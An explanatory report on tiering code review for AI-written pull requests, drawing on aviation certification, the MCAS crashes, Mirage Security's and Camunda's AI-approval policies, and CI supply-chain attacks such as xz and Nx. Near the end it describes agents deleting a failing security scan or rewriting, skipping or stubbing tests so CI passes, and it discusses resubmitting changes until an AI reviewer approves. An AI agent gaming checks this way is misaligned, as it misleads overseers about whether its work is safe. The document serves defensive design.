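The same reasoning applies to the tools used to develop and check airborne software. According to *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* from AdaCore, which sells compilers and analysis tools for such work, a tool needs qualification when it automates, reduces or replaces a step and nobody verifies its output. Engineers then check the tool instead, and how thoroughly they do so depends on the level of the airborne software and on how an error in the tool could affect it.

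For example, a code generator that turns design diagrams into source code needs no qualification if engineers review its output as they would a colleague's code. If they skip that review for level A software, the generator needs the strictest qualification, TQL-1, because it can put an error straight into the aircraft. A tool that measures test coverage needs only the lightest, TQL-5, because it can't add errors to the software and can at worst fail to reveal a gap in testing.

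Compilers can also insert errors, but they usually don't need to be qualified because engineers check their output by testing the compiled program. For level A software, engineers must also examine any machine code the compiler has added that has no counterpart in the source code.

By this standard, a coding agent needs no qualification if people properly review its changes. If its changes are merged unread, it is like the unreviewed code generator. An AI reviewer seems closer to the coverage tool, because it can miss faults but not introduce them. However, aviation has a stricter category for checking tools whose results justify dropping another check, and an AI reviewer whose approval replaces a human's fits that description.

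Today's agents seem unlikely to meet the stricter requirements. AdaCore stresses that qualification applies only to a specific project, and engineers must assess the tool again for the next one. A team whose agent moves to a new model every few months would have to reassess it each time. Tool qualification also mainly guards against accidental errors, whereas attackers have used build tools to plant malicious code, as with the xz backdoor.

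### How Boeing's MCAS got too low a rating

Everything in DO-178C depends on a rating that is set outside the standard. Holloway and Graydon point out that rating software too low, such as giving level A software a D rating, makes critical errors more likely to enter and go unnoticed. The hazard assessment for the Boeing 737 MAX included a rating that was too low.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a function in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software. When a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

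Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. According to the 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, Boeing chose this rating because it expected pilots to counter the stabiliser's movement with the control column alone, and they could also adjust the stabiliser or switch off its motor. The rating exempted Boeing from the more rigorous analyses of individual faults required for hazardous and catastrophic failures. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which the rules would not have allowed for a function whose failure was catastrophic.

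The original MCAS worked at high speed and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. A stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the change did not automatically make MCAS more dangerous, but it did call for a new assessment.

KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment had never included a stabiliser movement of the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing also had not properly considered repeated activations. After a pilot corrected the stabiliser, MCAS could reset and push the nose down again, which it did more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

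In its 2019 safety recommendation report on the assumptions behind the assessment, the US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing had moved the stabiliser in the simulator as MCAS would, without simulating the failed sensor that might cause this. A failed sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore dealt with only one of the problems that the airline crews faced all at once.

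The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic. The "major" rating held only if pilots reacted within a few seconds. In IEC 62304 terms, the crew was the outside risk control that justified the lower class, and Boeing had evidence from 2012 that this control could fail.

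The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the 2016 revision of MCAS to the FAA. FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions, concluded in 2019 that the certification documents had not been updated to match the design and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

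MCAS did what its requirements specified, so better-tested code would not have prevented the crashes. Holloway and Graydon had warned that DO-178C ensures only that software meets its requirements, so a team can follow the standard and still correctly implement bad requirements. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to act only once each time the nose angle rose too high.

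### Rating the component or rating the change

Pull-request tiers are usually based on the diff or the list of files it touches. Aviation and medicine rate each component in advance, based on an analysis of what its failure could do. The rating stays the same however small the change, even for a one-character edit to level A software. An author under pressure can make a diff look small or harmless, but has little influence over a rating that other people set months earlier.

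Developers need not repeat every check after each edit, even though the component's rating is fixed. For modified software, the FAA calls for a change impact analysis, in which developers work out how far the modification reaches and which verification they must redo. The diff therefore affects how much work the change requires, while the component's rating still determines how rigorous that work must be. A software company could similarly set a minimum number of reviewers for each service, then add more when the diff warrants it but never go below the minimum. Some organisations already classify whole services, as Amazon did for its retail systems.

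Rating software by possible harm in advance suits aircraft better than websites. An aircraft has a known set of functions, and its makers expect to spend years certifying it. A web company may have thousands of components whose connections change every week, and a full hazard analysis of each would be out of date before anyone finished it. Most teams could more realistically make a rough rating of the few dozen services that handle money, identity or irreplaceable data.

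Advance ratings can also go stale, as pre-approved change lists do. As a pull request, the 2016 MCAS revision would have raised a limit from 0.6 to 2.5. A tier based on size would probably have given it little review. A path rule for flight controls would have sent it to experienced reviewers, but they might have confirmed only that the new number matched the new requirement. A tier based on the component would have applied the checks for a "major" hazard, the rating on file. To catch the problem, someone had to ask whether the change made the worst possible failure worse. Teams can prompt that question by listing the settings that limit what a component may do, such as payment limits, permissions and the number of records a job may delete, and reassessing the component's rating whenever a pull request loosens one of them.

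## Mirage Security and Camunda: tiers set by path and change type

A software team can roughly rate the risk of its code in an afternoon by listing the files it considers dangerous, without the long safety analysis that aircraft makers use to rate components. Mirage Security, a San Francisco startup that works against voice phishing, adopted a policy of this kind in 2026. Its job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer* lists a team of five. According to Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, its throughput of code changes had risen by 146% in a year, adjusted for headcount, while every pull request still needed an engineer's sign-off.

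Under the new policy, an AI reviewer can approve a low-risk pull request by itself, but a high-risk one needs a human reviewer other than the author. Once a week, a human reviews everything the AI approved.

### The high-risk list

Mirage uses paths-filter, a free tool that compares the names of the changed files with a list of patterns. Asterisks stand for any text, so `**/*.tf` matches every file ending in .tf, in any folder. Mirage published a shortened version of its list. The examples of harm in the right-hand column are not part of the policy.

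| What the entry covers | Pattern | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | `**/*.tf` | Opens a database to the internet |
| CI workflows | `.github/workflows/**` | Switches off tests |
| Code ownership | `.github/CODEOWNERS` | Drops a required reviewer |
| Container definitions | `**/Dockerfile` | Ships an unsafe base system |
| Environment settings | `**/env.ts` | Connects to the wrong service |
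| Login tokens | `packages/tokens/**` | Lets an attacker pose as a customer |
| API contracts | `packages/contract/src/**` | Breaks programs that use the interface |
| Database migrations | `packages/shared/drizzle/**` | Locks or destroys data |
| Middleware, which handles every request | `services/api/src/http/middleware/**` | Skips the login check everywhere |
| Tenant boundaries, which separate customers | `services/api/src/modules/Organizations.ts` | Shows one customer another's data |
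| Dependencies | `**/package.json`, `pnpm-lock.yaml` | Brings in malicious outside code |

The published list also covers the identity service and the code that encrypts customers' data.

If any changed file matches, the whole pull request is high-risk, so large pull requests are much more likely to need human review. If 2% of the files that agents edit are on the list, and the edits fall at random, a 15-file pull request has a 26% chance of touching one and a 30-file pull request has a 45% chance. This gives agents and engineers a reason to keep risky and routine work in separate pull requests, which is mostly good.

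### The gate and the AI reviewer

Mirage classifies a pull request when it opens and again as it changes. A CI job named sdlc-gate then blocks the merge until the pull request has the required approval. For a high-risk change, the job adds a "human-review" label and removes any "ai-approved" label left from an earlier run. For a low-risk change, one approval from a human or the AI is enough, and the job labels the pull request if the approval came from the AI.

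The AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus, reads the diff, comments on particular lines and posts a summary that recommends approving the change or requesting more work. A separate step reads the summary and submits a formal GitHub review from a bot account, because the gate doesn't count an ordinary comment as an approval.

Any verdict short of a clear approval, including "Conditionally Approve", becomes a request for changes. This default helps only when the verdict is hesitant, because a model that has overlooked a fault will give a clear approval.

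Repeated attempts also weaken the default. Suppose the AI reviewer would approve a bad change one time in ten. An agent that makes small edits and resubmits has a 27% chance of getting the change through within three attempts, if each verdict is independent. A team copying this design could send a pull request to a human after the AI reviewer has refused it twice.

### A pull request the list catches, and one it misses

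Suppose an engineer asks an agent to show each user's last login on the customer dashboard. The agent changes eight dashboard files, none of them on the list. The AI approves, and the gate labels the pull request accordingly. The agent then finds that the page loads slowly and adds a database migration that creates an index.

The new file is in the listed migrations folder, so the next run classifies all nine files as high-risk. The gate removes the "ai-approved" label and waits for a human. The reviewer sees that building the index would lock a very large table while customers are using it, and asks for a different method. In *Review is the bottleneck now*, North (2026) calls a similar change, a twelve-line migration on a table with fifty million rows, one of the most dangerous things a team can ship. North's company, Rewind, makes backup software and has its own AI approval system.

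Suppose customers want to download their phishing reports. An agent adds a function to `Reports.ts`, an unlisted file. The function takes a report's number from the web address and returns the report. It checks that the user has logged in, but not that the report belongs to the user's company. Anyone with an account can read other customers' reports by changing the number.

No changed file matches the list. The agent didn't change the middleware or `Organizations.ts`. Its tests confirm that customers can download their own reports, and CI passes. If the AI reviewer also misses the omission, the change merges without a human reading it.

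Both pull requests could seriously harm customers, but only one touches a file whose name indicates the risk. Mirage's list covers the code that defines the boundary between customers. Hundreds of other files may also have to keep customers separate, and a mistake in any of them can breach that boundary.

### Changes to the rules themselves

Mirage also treats the classification script and its workflow as high-risk, so nobody can shorten the list without a human reviewer. Otherwise, one small pull request could delete the entry for migrations, and the next could alter the database as a low-risk change.

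Auditors know this precaution from ordinary change management. *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends alerting every administrator when someone modifies a rule set and requiring a second administrator's approval for critical changes. Rewind protects its policy file the same way, and its AI reviewer never edits its own instructions.

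The list of protected files can protect itself only if the gate checks each pull request against the copy already in the main branch. If the gate used the copy in the pull request, an author could delete an entry and the gate would apply the shortened list to that same change. The list also needs to include any file that steers the AI reviewer, such as the instructions for coding agents if the reviewer also reads them.

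The requirement for a human "who is not the PR author" has the same gap as other separation-of-duties rules, because an engineer can approve a pull request that an agent opened on their instructions. A team that wants a second person's judgement has to record who gave the agent its task and bar that person from being the only approver.

### Rereading the low tier every Friday

Each Friday, a scheduled job gathers the merged pull requests, and a human reviews every one that only the AI approved. Mirage treats the findings as feedback on its tooling. In the reports example, the reviewer might notice the missing check, have the team fix it, and add `Reports.ts` to the list.

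If the change merged on Monday and went live at once, customers' reports had by then been exposed for four days, and fixing the fault doesn't undo any downloads made in that time. A weekly review limits how long a fault lasts, so it suits mistakes that build up slowly or that the team can reverse.

The Friday review also lets Mirage estimate how often the list fails, and reading every AI-approved merge is much better for this than reading a sample. Suppose five of 1,000 such merges should have been high-risk. A random 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, while in a full review a person sees them all. Deciding whether a change was in the right tier is also easier than finding every bug in it, so a fairly quick read can still be useful.

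Review time grows with the number of merges. At five minutes each, 100 merges take more than eight hours. At one minute each, they take an hour and 40 minutes, but the reviewer can do little more than skim. Mirage has mainly removed the waiting, since authors no longer stop for a reviewer and one person can read the changes in a batch. If agents triple the output again, the company will have to spend more time reviewing on Fridays, read faster or read only a sample.

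Rewind chose a lighter quarterly check, in which it compares the revert rates of AI-approved and human-approved changes, looks at incidents linked to AI approvals and reads a sample of the AI's comments. North reports no reverts or incidents from AI-approved changes so far, but the system had been approving pull requests for only a week. At about 40 pull requests a day, with about 40% eligible, that is around a hundred approvals at most. Having no failures in a hundred changes is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

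### What SOC 2 asks for

Mirage needed its auditors' agreement because it undergoes SOC 2 audits, in which an outside accountant examines a service company's controls and reports on them for its customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for these audits in its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). Criterion CC8.1, on change management, requires that a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to meet its objectives.

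Accompanying notes, called points of focus, describe what this usually involves, including a process for approving changes before implementation and another for emergency changes. Neither the criterion nor these notes require a human to approve changes. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the 2022 revision left the criteria unchanged and that a company doesn't have to meet every point of focus.

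This allows Mirage's policy, which the company worked out with its auditors, Richey May. Every change has a recorded approval before it merges, and a person has to approve the dangerous ones. The rules are in code, so an auditor can read them and check the labels against the list of merges. A person looks at the remaining changes in the Friday review, but only after they have merged, so the prior approval for low-risk changes comes from the AI.

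Some readings of SOC 2 are stricter. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the audit firm Wolf & Company, takes the revised guidance to mean that companies must separate duties so that nobody can approve or test their own work. An AI reviewer arguably meets this requirement when a person wrote the code, but that is harder to argue when another copy of the same model wrote it.

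The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) makes a more basic objection: auditors value code review because it establishes that someone understood the change and is accountable for it. The blog cites a supposed SOC 2 rule that "authorized personnel" must review all code changes, but CC8.1 contains no such sentence. The objection still has force without it. If an AI-approved change exposes customers' data, Mirage can point to the engineer who submitted the change, the people who wrote the list or whoever read the change on Friday, but none of them was responsible for understanding it before it merged. Rewind requires a human to press the merge button on any pull request written by an agent and makes that person accountable for it, but this doesn't ensure that the person has read the code.

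Auditors evidently had no common position. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asked other customers of Vanta, a compliance software company, whether anyone had passed an audit without human approvers for some tiers, and how to stop Vanta's automated tests from flagging every merge without human approval as a failure. An auditor who accepts a policy like Mirage's accepts that the company controls its changes in a defined way, but this doesn't show that the AI reviewer catches bad code.

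### Camunda's exemption for CI and configuration

Camunda, which makes software for automating business processes, has a team that maintains the shared repository for its code. The team's written policy, Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes*, requires a second person to review each pull request. It makes an exception for low-risk changes that have already had an AI review:

- "linear" fixes to CI jobs and release processes, which presumably means straightforward ones
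- configuration changes
- documentation updates
- small changes to internal tools
- corrections of errors and typos.

Everything else needs a human, especially changes to production or business logic.

The two companies put some of the same files at opposite ends of the risk scale. A fix to a CI workflow always needs human review at Mirage but can skip it at Camunda. The same may be true of a change to an environment setting.

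Mirage has good reason to be strict about CI changes, because its low tier depends on CI checks. An error in a workflow could disable the tests, the classifier or the gate, and every later pull request would get less checking than the policy requires. CI jobs often hold the passwords for publishing software, and attackers have hidden malicious code in build files, as in the xz backdoor.

Camunda's choice makes sense for a team whose daily work is CI. A broken shared CI job can delay everyone who uses the repository. If 40 engineers each lose a quarter of their time, at $100 an hour, waiting an hour for a reviewer costs $1,000. If the fix has a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm and the reviewer catches half the faults, the review is worth the wait only if the harm would cost more than $200,000. Many faulty CI fixes are also discovered within minutes, when the job fails again.

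That reasoning doesn't hold for a fix that makes a job pass when it should fail. An engineer might stop a flaky test from blocking merges by telling the job to ignore errors. The job then passes, nobody complains, and the tests no longer protect anything. A faulty release job is similarly dangerous because it can send customers the wrong version. The exemption for configuration is the hardest to defend as a blanket rule, since bad configuration has caused worldwide outages at companies such as Google Cloud and Cloudflare.

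Camunda's categories describe the type of change, so someone has to decide whether a pull request fits. That person can use knowledge that isn't in a path rule. An engineer can tell that one edit to a workflow file corrects a misspelled folder name while another edit to the same file removes a security scan. But authors who classify their own work have an incentive to call it low-risk, much as IT staff stretch the definition of a standard change.

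Camunda's exception is also worded more loosely than Mirage's gate. It requires only an AI review, whereas Mirage requires the AI's approval. Read literally, Camunda's policy would let an author merge after an unfavourable AI review, though the team may well not work that way.

Teams can also use change types to require human review. Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a team in which a human always reviews changes to data models and APIs. Team members still get a notification of every pull request, so they can choose to read those that don't require review.

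### What a path rule can and can't do

Path rules have several advantages over judgement. The same files always get the same tier, however persuasively the change is described, and an engineer can predict the tier before starting work. The check takes almost no time or compute. When an auditor asks why a change merged without human review, the team can point to a line in a file.

The rule is weak because it classifies changes by file name rather than by what they do, so a small difference in a name can change the tier. Mirage's infrastructure pattern matches files ending in `.tf` but not `.tfvars` files, which supply values to the same code. A one-line edit to a `.tfvars` file might decide which computers can reach a database. The container pattern matches `Dockerfile` but not `Dockerfile.prod`. Mirage's full list may cover both of these omissions, but any team writing such a list has to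 think of every variant.

Names can also make a change look riskier than it is. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, a study of coding agents, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and descriptions of pull requests for security words, then checked the matches by hand. Only about half were about security. Every match for "encryption" was genuine, but matches for broad words such as "token" and "patch" were genuine only 13% to 37% of the time. A path rule built on the word "token" would probably also put many changes in the high-risk tier by mistake.

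A list also goes out of date as engineers reorganise the code. Suppose someone moves half of `Organizations.ts` into a new file. That pull request gets a human review because it edits the listed file. But if nobody adds the new file to the list, later edits to the new file count as low-risk, even though the code does the same job as before.

This happens because Mirage treats anything unlisted as low-risk, even if nobody has assessed it, although it refuses doubtful verdicts from the AI reviewer. The medical-device rule does the opposite and puts unclassified software in the strictest class. A list that named the safe files and required human review for everything else would have caught the faulty `Reports.ts`, but it would also send most ordinary product work back to the review queue that Mirage was trying to escape. A reasonable compromise is to treat new folders and services as high-risk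 until someone has rated them.

Teams can find many of the gaps in a path list before relying on it. At Rewind, an AI model scanned each repository and proposed paths that should always need human review, and people then corrected the proposals one repository at a time. Before building its system, Rewind also ran about 3,000 past pull requests through a simulation to see what the AI would approve. A team can run the equivalent test on a path list in minutes by checking which tier the changes behind past incidents and reverts would have landed in.

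### How closely people review agents' security changes

Siddiq and colleagues also measured how people treat agents' security changes when they do review them. They examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in popular GitHub repositories, nearly all from 2025, and confirmed that 1,293 concerned security.

Of the agents' security pull requests that had closed, 61.5% had merged, compared with 77.3% of their other pull requests. The median time from opening to closing was 3.92 hours for security pull requests and 0.11 hours, or under seven minutes, for the others. Security pull requests also received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for the others.

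Much of the gap in merge rates comes from size. Security and non-security pull requests merged at nearly the same rate when their descriptions were short or medium-length. Among those with long descriptions, which included three quarters of the security changes, 53.4% of security changes merged, compared with 60.2% of the others. Description length is a crude measure of size, and a pull request that stays open for hours may be waiting for review. Still, the extra comments suggest people look harder when they recognise a security change.

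Security changes may often go unrecognised, because agents frequently added or extended authentication as part of an ordinary feature, without presenting the pull request as security work. A path rule helps if the feature touches a listed login file, since it brings in a reviewer regardless of the title. If the new check is in an unlisted file, neither the title nor the path identifies it as a security change.

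Changes to security configuration, such as access rules, typically closed fastest. Half closed within 52 minutes, compared with about ten hours for new security features. Many were probably simple, but a few took so long that this category had the highest average. The study measured time and acceptance, not whether the merged changes were safe, so these figures can't justify exempting configuration from human review.

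## The xz backdoor and CI attacks: danger in test and build files

Test data can hide an attack, so it isn't safe to put it in the low tier just because customers never run it. In early 2024 someone used two test files to hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in xz Utils, a set of free compression tools found on most Linux systems. Freund (2024) disclosed it on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Freund, who is not a security researcher, found it after noticing that remote logins on a development version of Debian Linux were using too much processor time.

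### From the test folder to the login program

Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files in the repository's test folder. One was named as a deliberately corrupted sample, which a compression library needs to check that it rejects damaged input. The rest of the code was in a build script in the release archive, the package that Linux distributions download and compile, but not in the repository.

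When a distribution compiled xz, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and altered the build to include it in the finished library. The script did this only under certain conditions, such as when xz was being built as a Debian or RPM package, so a developer who compiled xz by hand to investigate would probably have got a clean copy.

Although xz is a compression tool, the backdoor in it threatened much more than compression. Debian and several other distributions connect ssh, the standard program for remote logins, to a system component that uses the xz library. Through that connection, the backdoor could intercept the ssh server's check of a user's key. Freund had not yet worked out exactly what it let an attacker do, but thought it likely to give some form of unauthorised access. The affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release distributions. The backdoor was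 discovered because failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

### What a reviewer could have seen

A path rule that puts the test folder in the low tier would have let both files through. A higher tier might not have stopped them either. A diff of a compressed file shows little more than that the file has changed, and a reviewer who opened a corrupted sample would expect gibberish. Even a careful reviewer's chance of catching the harm, d in the earlier formula, is therefore close to zero.

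Reviewers can ask which test uses a binary test file. Freund found that no test in xz 5.6.0 used either of the two files that hid the backdoor, and a CI job could detect unused files automatically. An attacker who knew about the check could add a token test, so a stricter rule is to require a readable script that generates each file. Anyone could then run the script and compare its output with the committed file.

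Reviewers had a second chance to catch the backdoor in version 5.6.1. The hidden code had been causing crashes and memory errors in some configurations, and the new version contained attempted workarounds and adjusted malicious code. A reviewer might have asked why a memory problem called for new test data. But most review policies are designed for authors who want their mistakes caught. This committer was discussing the "fixes" openly on mailing lists, and Freund thought it more likely that the committer was involved than that someone had broken into their computer.

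Diff review could not have caught the build script, because the script never appeared in a diff. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) noted that the repository looked normal, while the release archives contained the compromised code. Release archives of C programs often include generated build files that the repository lacks, so a mismatch isn't suspicious in itself. A team can make sure each release matches the reviewed code by having CI build it from that code and a second machine repeat the build and compare the results.

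The team can also delete the test folder before the release build starts, so that code hidden there can't get into the product. This is a simple version of the partitioning that aviation requires. Test data therefore belongs in a low tier only if the release build can't read it.

### What a CI workflow can reach

A workflow is a short text file that specifies which commands CI runs and when. Those commands may be able to read the project's secrets (stored passwords and access keys), publish new versions, and access the repository, though the file is easy to mistake for housekeeping. The workflow also determines which checks a change has to pass.

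GitHub (2026) warns about workflows that start when an outsider opens a pull request but run with the project's own access token, secrets and cache. If such a workflow runs code from the pull request, that code gets access to all three before anyone has reviewed or merged it, so a review tier offers no protection. Since June 2026, GitHub's standard step for fetching code has blocked the common forms of this mistake by default.

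The team behind Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installs a week, merged a workflow with a related flaw on 21 August 2025. The workflow only checked that pull request titles followed the team's format. The flaw let an outsider run commands by putting them in a title, according to the team's advisory, as republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL.

Six hours later, someone pointed this out on X. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow within half an hour. They didn't expect any secrets to be at risk, since the title check had no access to them. However, outdated branches still contained the workflow, and on 24 August an attacker opened a pull request against one of them. The title check could write to the repository and start other workflows, so the attacker used it to start the publishing workflow, which held the key for publishing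 Nx on npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages.

Two days later, the attacker began publishing malicious versions of Nx that searched users' computers for sensitive data and posted what they found in public GitHub repositories. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the company's account of the incident, reports that these versions were available for four hours. If installs were spread evenly over time, there would have been about 140,000 in those four hours, though many would have fetched older, safe versions.

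Nx had frequent SOC 2 audits and required code owners to explicitly approve every pull request. But part of the danger was in a repository setting that no diff would have shown. GitHub had made read-only access the default for workflows in new repositories in February 2023, but Nx's older repository still gave them write access. A reviewer had to know about that setting and the publishing workflow to rate the title check correctly. The title check belonged on the same level as publishing when rated by its worst possible failure, as in aviation.

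Strumpflohner concludes that reviews will sometimes miss things, so the damage has to be limited when they do. Nx has stopped using a stored publishing key and now requires a person to approve each release. GitHub has since closed the route through old branches. Its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that, from 8 December 2025, `pull_request_target` workflows would always come from the repository's default branch.

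### Attacks that need no pull request

Workflows often use ready-made steps, called actions, from other projects. One popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a pull request changes, as paths-filter does for Mirage's gate. In March 2025 attackers changed several of the action's version labels to point to malicious code. Projects that used those labels ran the malicious code the next time their CI started. Nobody had edited a file in their repositories, so there was no change to assign to a tier.

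OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, reports that the attack affected over 23,000 repositories. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, warned that the attack could expose access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private encryption keys. The Hacker News (2025) cites an estimate from the security firm Endor Labs that only 218 repositories, fewer than 1% of those affected, exposed secrets. The attackers had first targeted a project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, but could not use its secrets or publish packages.

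The chain of thefts also began in a workflow. SC Media's *Exposed SpotBugs token caused GitHub supply chain intrusion, report finds* traces it to a maintainer of another project, SpotBugs, who had put a personal access token into a CI workflow the previous November. Attackers stole the token within weeks and used it to get the next one.

Teams can protect themselves by pinning each action to an exact commit instead of a version tag, since an attacker can't make a commit hash point to different code. Each update then requires an edit to a workflow file, which a path rule can send to a reviewer.

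A similar attack in 2026 did more harm. It compromised Trivy, a security scanner that many companies run in CI. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33634 Detail*, an attacker used stolen credentials on 19 March to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub action to code that steals credentials. On the same day, someone obtained a key to the European Commission's cloud accounts. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, attributes this to the Trivy compromise and warns that the stolen data may concern 42 of the Commission's internal clients and at least 29 other EU bodies. The attribution is an inference, but a good one. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) lists the grounds, including the date and the Commission's use of a compromised version at the time.

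Two larger campaigns followed in the autumn, and both relied on accounts that already had write access. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October the attackers added a single file with the message "Add security audit workflow". The workflow performed no audit and sent the repository's credentials to an outside server. In November, attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests titled "docs: dependency audit notes" in 61,764 repositories. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) explains that these pull requests were meant to confirm that each account could write to the repository. The attackers then pushed a script that steals secrets, which ran in more than 1,800 repositories, and undid the change within a minute.

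Anyone who classified these changes by their descriptions would have seen documentation and a security improvement. Path rules would have rated the workflow files correctly, but a rating only matters if the repository blocks direct pushes. The November script could also forge passing status checks to get past such blocks. Forged checks are a serious problem for auto-merge, which depends on passing checks, and for any gate that reports its decision as a status check. GitHub's required reviewer rule is safer here because the platform enforces the approval.

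### Agents that change code and infrastructure together

Coding agents edit CI workflows during ordinary product work. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, published in October 2026, covers 26,999 merged pull requests that people and six coding agents opened in June and July 2025 in GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. In both of its datasets, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed application code and infrastructure files together, and more than 70% of those included changes to CI.

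Combined changes tend to be larger than others, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of infrastructure with the effect of size. To avoid this, the researchers paired each combined pull request with one that changed only application code. Both had to come from the same agent, involve the same kind of code and group of programming languages, and change a similar number of application files. Either both changed tests or neither did. The researchers excluded roughly a third of the combined pull requests because they had no close match. They matched human-written pull requests by the same criteria, except for the agent.

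| Matched pull requests | Merged with no outside review or comment: application code only | Merged with no outside review or comment: infrastructure too |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

In one dataset, people were slightly more likely to look at an agent's change if it also included infrastructure files. In the other they were less likely to, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Evidently infrastructure files don't reliably attract extra scrutiny. Agents and human authors differ more clearly, since only about a fifth of the humans' combined changes received no review or comment. The agents' combined changes that nobody commented on merged in a median of about half an hour.

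The evidence that combined changes merge more slowly is also mixed. In AIDev, they took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, compared with 3.5 hours for the changes they were matched with, but the median difference within a pair was 50 minutes. MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay.

A separate result covers 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors, meaning authors with no formal role in the project, whether or not the changes touched infrastructure. People's pull requests received a review 82.7% of the time and agents' 63.6%. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the researchers estimated that the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents. That figure makes the gap sound wider than it is, because odds compare reviewed with unreviewed changes. The odds were about 4.8 to 1 for people and 1.7 to 1 for agents, while the review rate was 19 percentage points lower for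 agents.

These figures count changes with no recorded review, so a change that a maintainer read carefully and merged without commenting would count as uninspected. Some of the agent accounts without a formal role may also have been working for a maintainer, who set the task and read the result. The share of changes that nobody read is therefore probably lower than 43% to 56%, and the study didn't measure whether those changes did any harm. Matching also can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as the purpose of each change.

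### Changes that edit their own checks

The study's most useful point for tier design, which doesn't depend on these percentages, is that a pull request that edits the workflow meant to test it may pass because of the edit. Suppose an agent adds a payment feature, the security scan fails, and the agent decides the scan is misconfigured and removes it from the workflow. CI now passes, and if auto-merge is on, the feature is merged. The researchers call this a circular verification failure. They recommend turning off auto-merge for infrastructure paths and requiring approval from a person other than the author. Mirage's path list sends workflow files to a human for much the same reason.

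Splitting the pull request also helps. If a person reviews and merges the workflow edit first, the feature then has to pass checks that its own pull request didn't change.

An agent can do the same thing with a test. Suppose a test requires login sessions to expire after 30 minutes. An agent rewrites the session code and mistakenly makes sessions last 24 hours. The test fails, so the agent changes the expected value to 24 hours, and CI passes. The diff shows one new number in a test file, which might be right, because tests go out of date when a team decides the product should behave differently. An agent can also delete the test, mark it to be skipped, or replace the part under test with a stand-in that always returns the expected answer.

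The blast radius of a test is the code it checks, so weakening a test does harm beyond the change that weakened it. Suppose a test would catch a fault in one of every 200 changes to a module, and the module gets 400 changes a year. Without the test, two more faults a year get through. If each fault costs $5,000, removing the test costs $10,000 a year, enough for 400 reviews at $25 each.

CI can spot the worst cases with little extra work by running the main branch's old tests against the new code. If they all pass, the agent didn't weaken a test to get this change through, although a deleted test still leaves later changes unprotected. If some fail, a reviewer can check whether anyone wanted the behaviour to change. In the session example, the reviewer would then answer a question about 24-hour logins, which is much easier than judging whether a diff looks right.

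New tests are less worrying because they don't change existing checks. But CI still runs them, so a malicious test could steal any secret available to the test job. Test jobs should run without secrets where possible. Meta goes further and excludes test-related automation from automatic merging.

Changes to tests and lockfiles can put harmful code into a product. Code hidden in xz's test files ended up in the login program, and lockfiles record which exact versions of outside packages to install. In the two datasets, 25.4% and 17.7% of the agents' pull requests touched only documentation, tests or lockfiles. The study describes this work as non-functional maintenance, and teams will be tempted to auto-merge all of it because that would spare reviewers up to about a quarter of the agents' changes. The tiers below are instead based on what each type of file can affect, with two reviewers where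 one bad change could affect everyone who installs the product.

| File that looks low-risk | What it can reach | Review tier |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed or other unreadable test data | The finished product, if the release build can read it | One reviewer, who can regenerate the file from a script |
| New tests | Any secrets available to the test job | Auto-merge if the job has no secrets and existing tests are unchanged |
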